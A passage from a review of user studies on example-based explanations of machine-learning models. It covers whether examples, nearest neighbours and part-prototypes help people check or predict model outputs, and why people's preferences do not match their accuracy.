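The study is small, and Chen and colleagues call its statistics exploratory. The gain from neighbours over working alone was significant for biographies (p = 0.04) but not quite for income (p = 0.07). People shown neighbours also saw two true answers that the feature display did not include. Copying the nearest neighbour's answer would have been right only 60% to 63% of the time, so people must have done more than copy. But the study does not show how well they would have done if they had seen the true answers without the model's predictions for the neighbours.

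### Any examples or better ones

Two separate comparisons are necessary to find out whether choosing examples well is worth the trouble. A group without examples shows whether examples help at all, and a group with the same number of differently chosen examples shows whether the choice matters. Few experiments include both:

| Experiment | Group or stage without examples | Other examples for comparison |
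|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Yes | Yes |
| Two scripts, 2022 | No | No |
| Kannada numerals, 2025 | No | Yes |
| Income and biographies | Yes, but also without the model | No |

In the hotel-review experiment, practice with examples helped a little, but two methods of selecting the examples did no better than random selection. The practice also included feedback and coloured words, so the examples may not account for all of the improvement. Both methods selected reviews for their important words rather than for being typical, so k-medoids or MMD-critic might have succeeded where they failed.

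The 2025 Kannada experiment is better evidence that the choice of examples matters, at least for catching errors. But it doesn't show that typical examples are better than none. If nearest neighbours make errors look acceptable, typical examples could do better just by misleading people less.

Earlier studies have similar gaps. The animal-sorting pilot included only four people in the second comparison, the recipe experiment omitted that comparison, and the medical students rated heart recordings but did not have to use them to make a diagnosis.

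### Predicting the model

None of these experiments asked people to predict what a model would do. Agreeing or disagreeing with an answer on the screen is a different task, because a person can do it well just by knowing digits.

*ConSim* (2025) describes a fuller test in three phases. The participant, who can be a person or a language model, first learns about the task and may see a general explanation of the model. The participant then sees examples with the model's answers, and possibly explanations of those answers. Finally, the participant predicts the model's answers for new cases. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Hase and Bansal (2020) describe another version, in which the participant sees one case with the model's answer and an explanation, then predicts the answer after the case is altered. In the income task, the participant might predict the forest's answer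 if the same person worked 20 hours a week instead of 50.

According to an online summary of *Evaluating XAI A comparison of rule based and example based explanations*, people who saw rules were better at naming the factor that had decided the system's advice, but neither rules nor examples taught people to predict the advice. This evidence is weak because it is second-hand and lacks details of the sample. It fits the earlier results for image classifiers and propaganda detection, where examples helped little or not at all with prediction. In the study of fuel-efficient cars, however, prototypes did somewhat better than Shapley values.

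### Helpful, or only pleasant

People do not always prefer the explanation that helps them most. In the income and biography study, 11 of the 26 participants preferred the feature contributions, ten preferred the neighbours and five had no preference. Seven of the 11 who preferred the feature contributions had made better decisions with the neighbours. Some participants liked the coloured words because they made reading faster, but one complained that they made people "think less".

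In the hotel review study, people's opinions of the training also didn't match their accuracy. Ninety per cent of those who trained with both guidelines and spaced examples called the training useful, a significantly higher share than among those who trained with random examples, but the random-example group had the highest accuracy. In both of Ford and Keane's studies, people found examples most helpful when the network was right, which is when they needed help least. People can easily see when an image matches its neighbours, and they may mistake that ease for helpfulness.

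For *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. The participants ranged from beginners to ornithologists. They looked at three of the app's identifications, two of them wrong, with four kinds of explanation: a heat map, similar whole photographs, a list of named features with numerical weights, and part-prototypes, which were boxes around parts of the bird, each paired with a similar part of a stored photograph.

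Fourteen of the 20 participants named part-prototypes as their favourite. Several said that birders think and teach this way, by pointing to a wing bar or the shape of a beak. They found whole photographs easy to understand but often uninformative, because they do not show which features matter. The app already displays pictures of each bird, so a few more seemed to add little.

Many participants wanted the explanations to teach them to identify birds on their own, which is a different goal from checking the app. One expert doubted that whole photographs would help beginners with difficult birds, which differ only subtly. The results for Kannada numerals support that doubt. Another participant worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would teach people something false.

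The interviews did not measure how well participants could identify birds or catch the app's mistakes. The explanations were also mock-ups. Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's models, so they designed the matching parts themselves. Real part-prototype networks often make less convincing matches, as the tests by Davoodi and colleagues showed, so the 14 votes were for an idealized version of part-prototypes.
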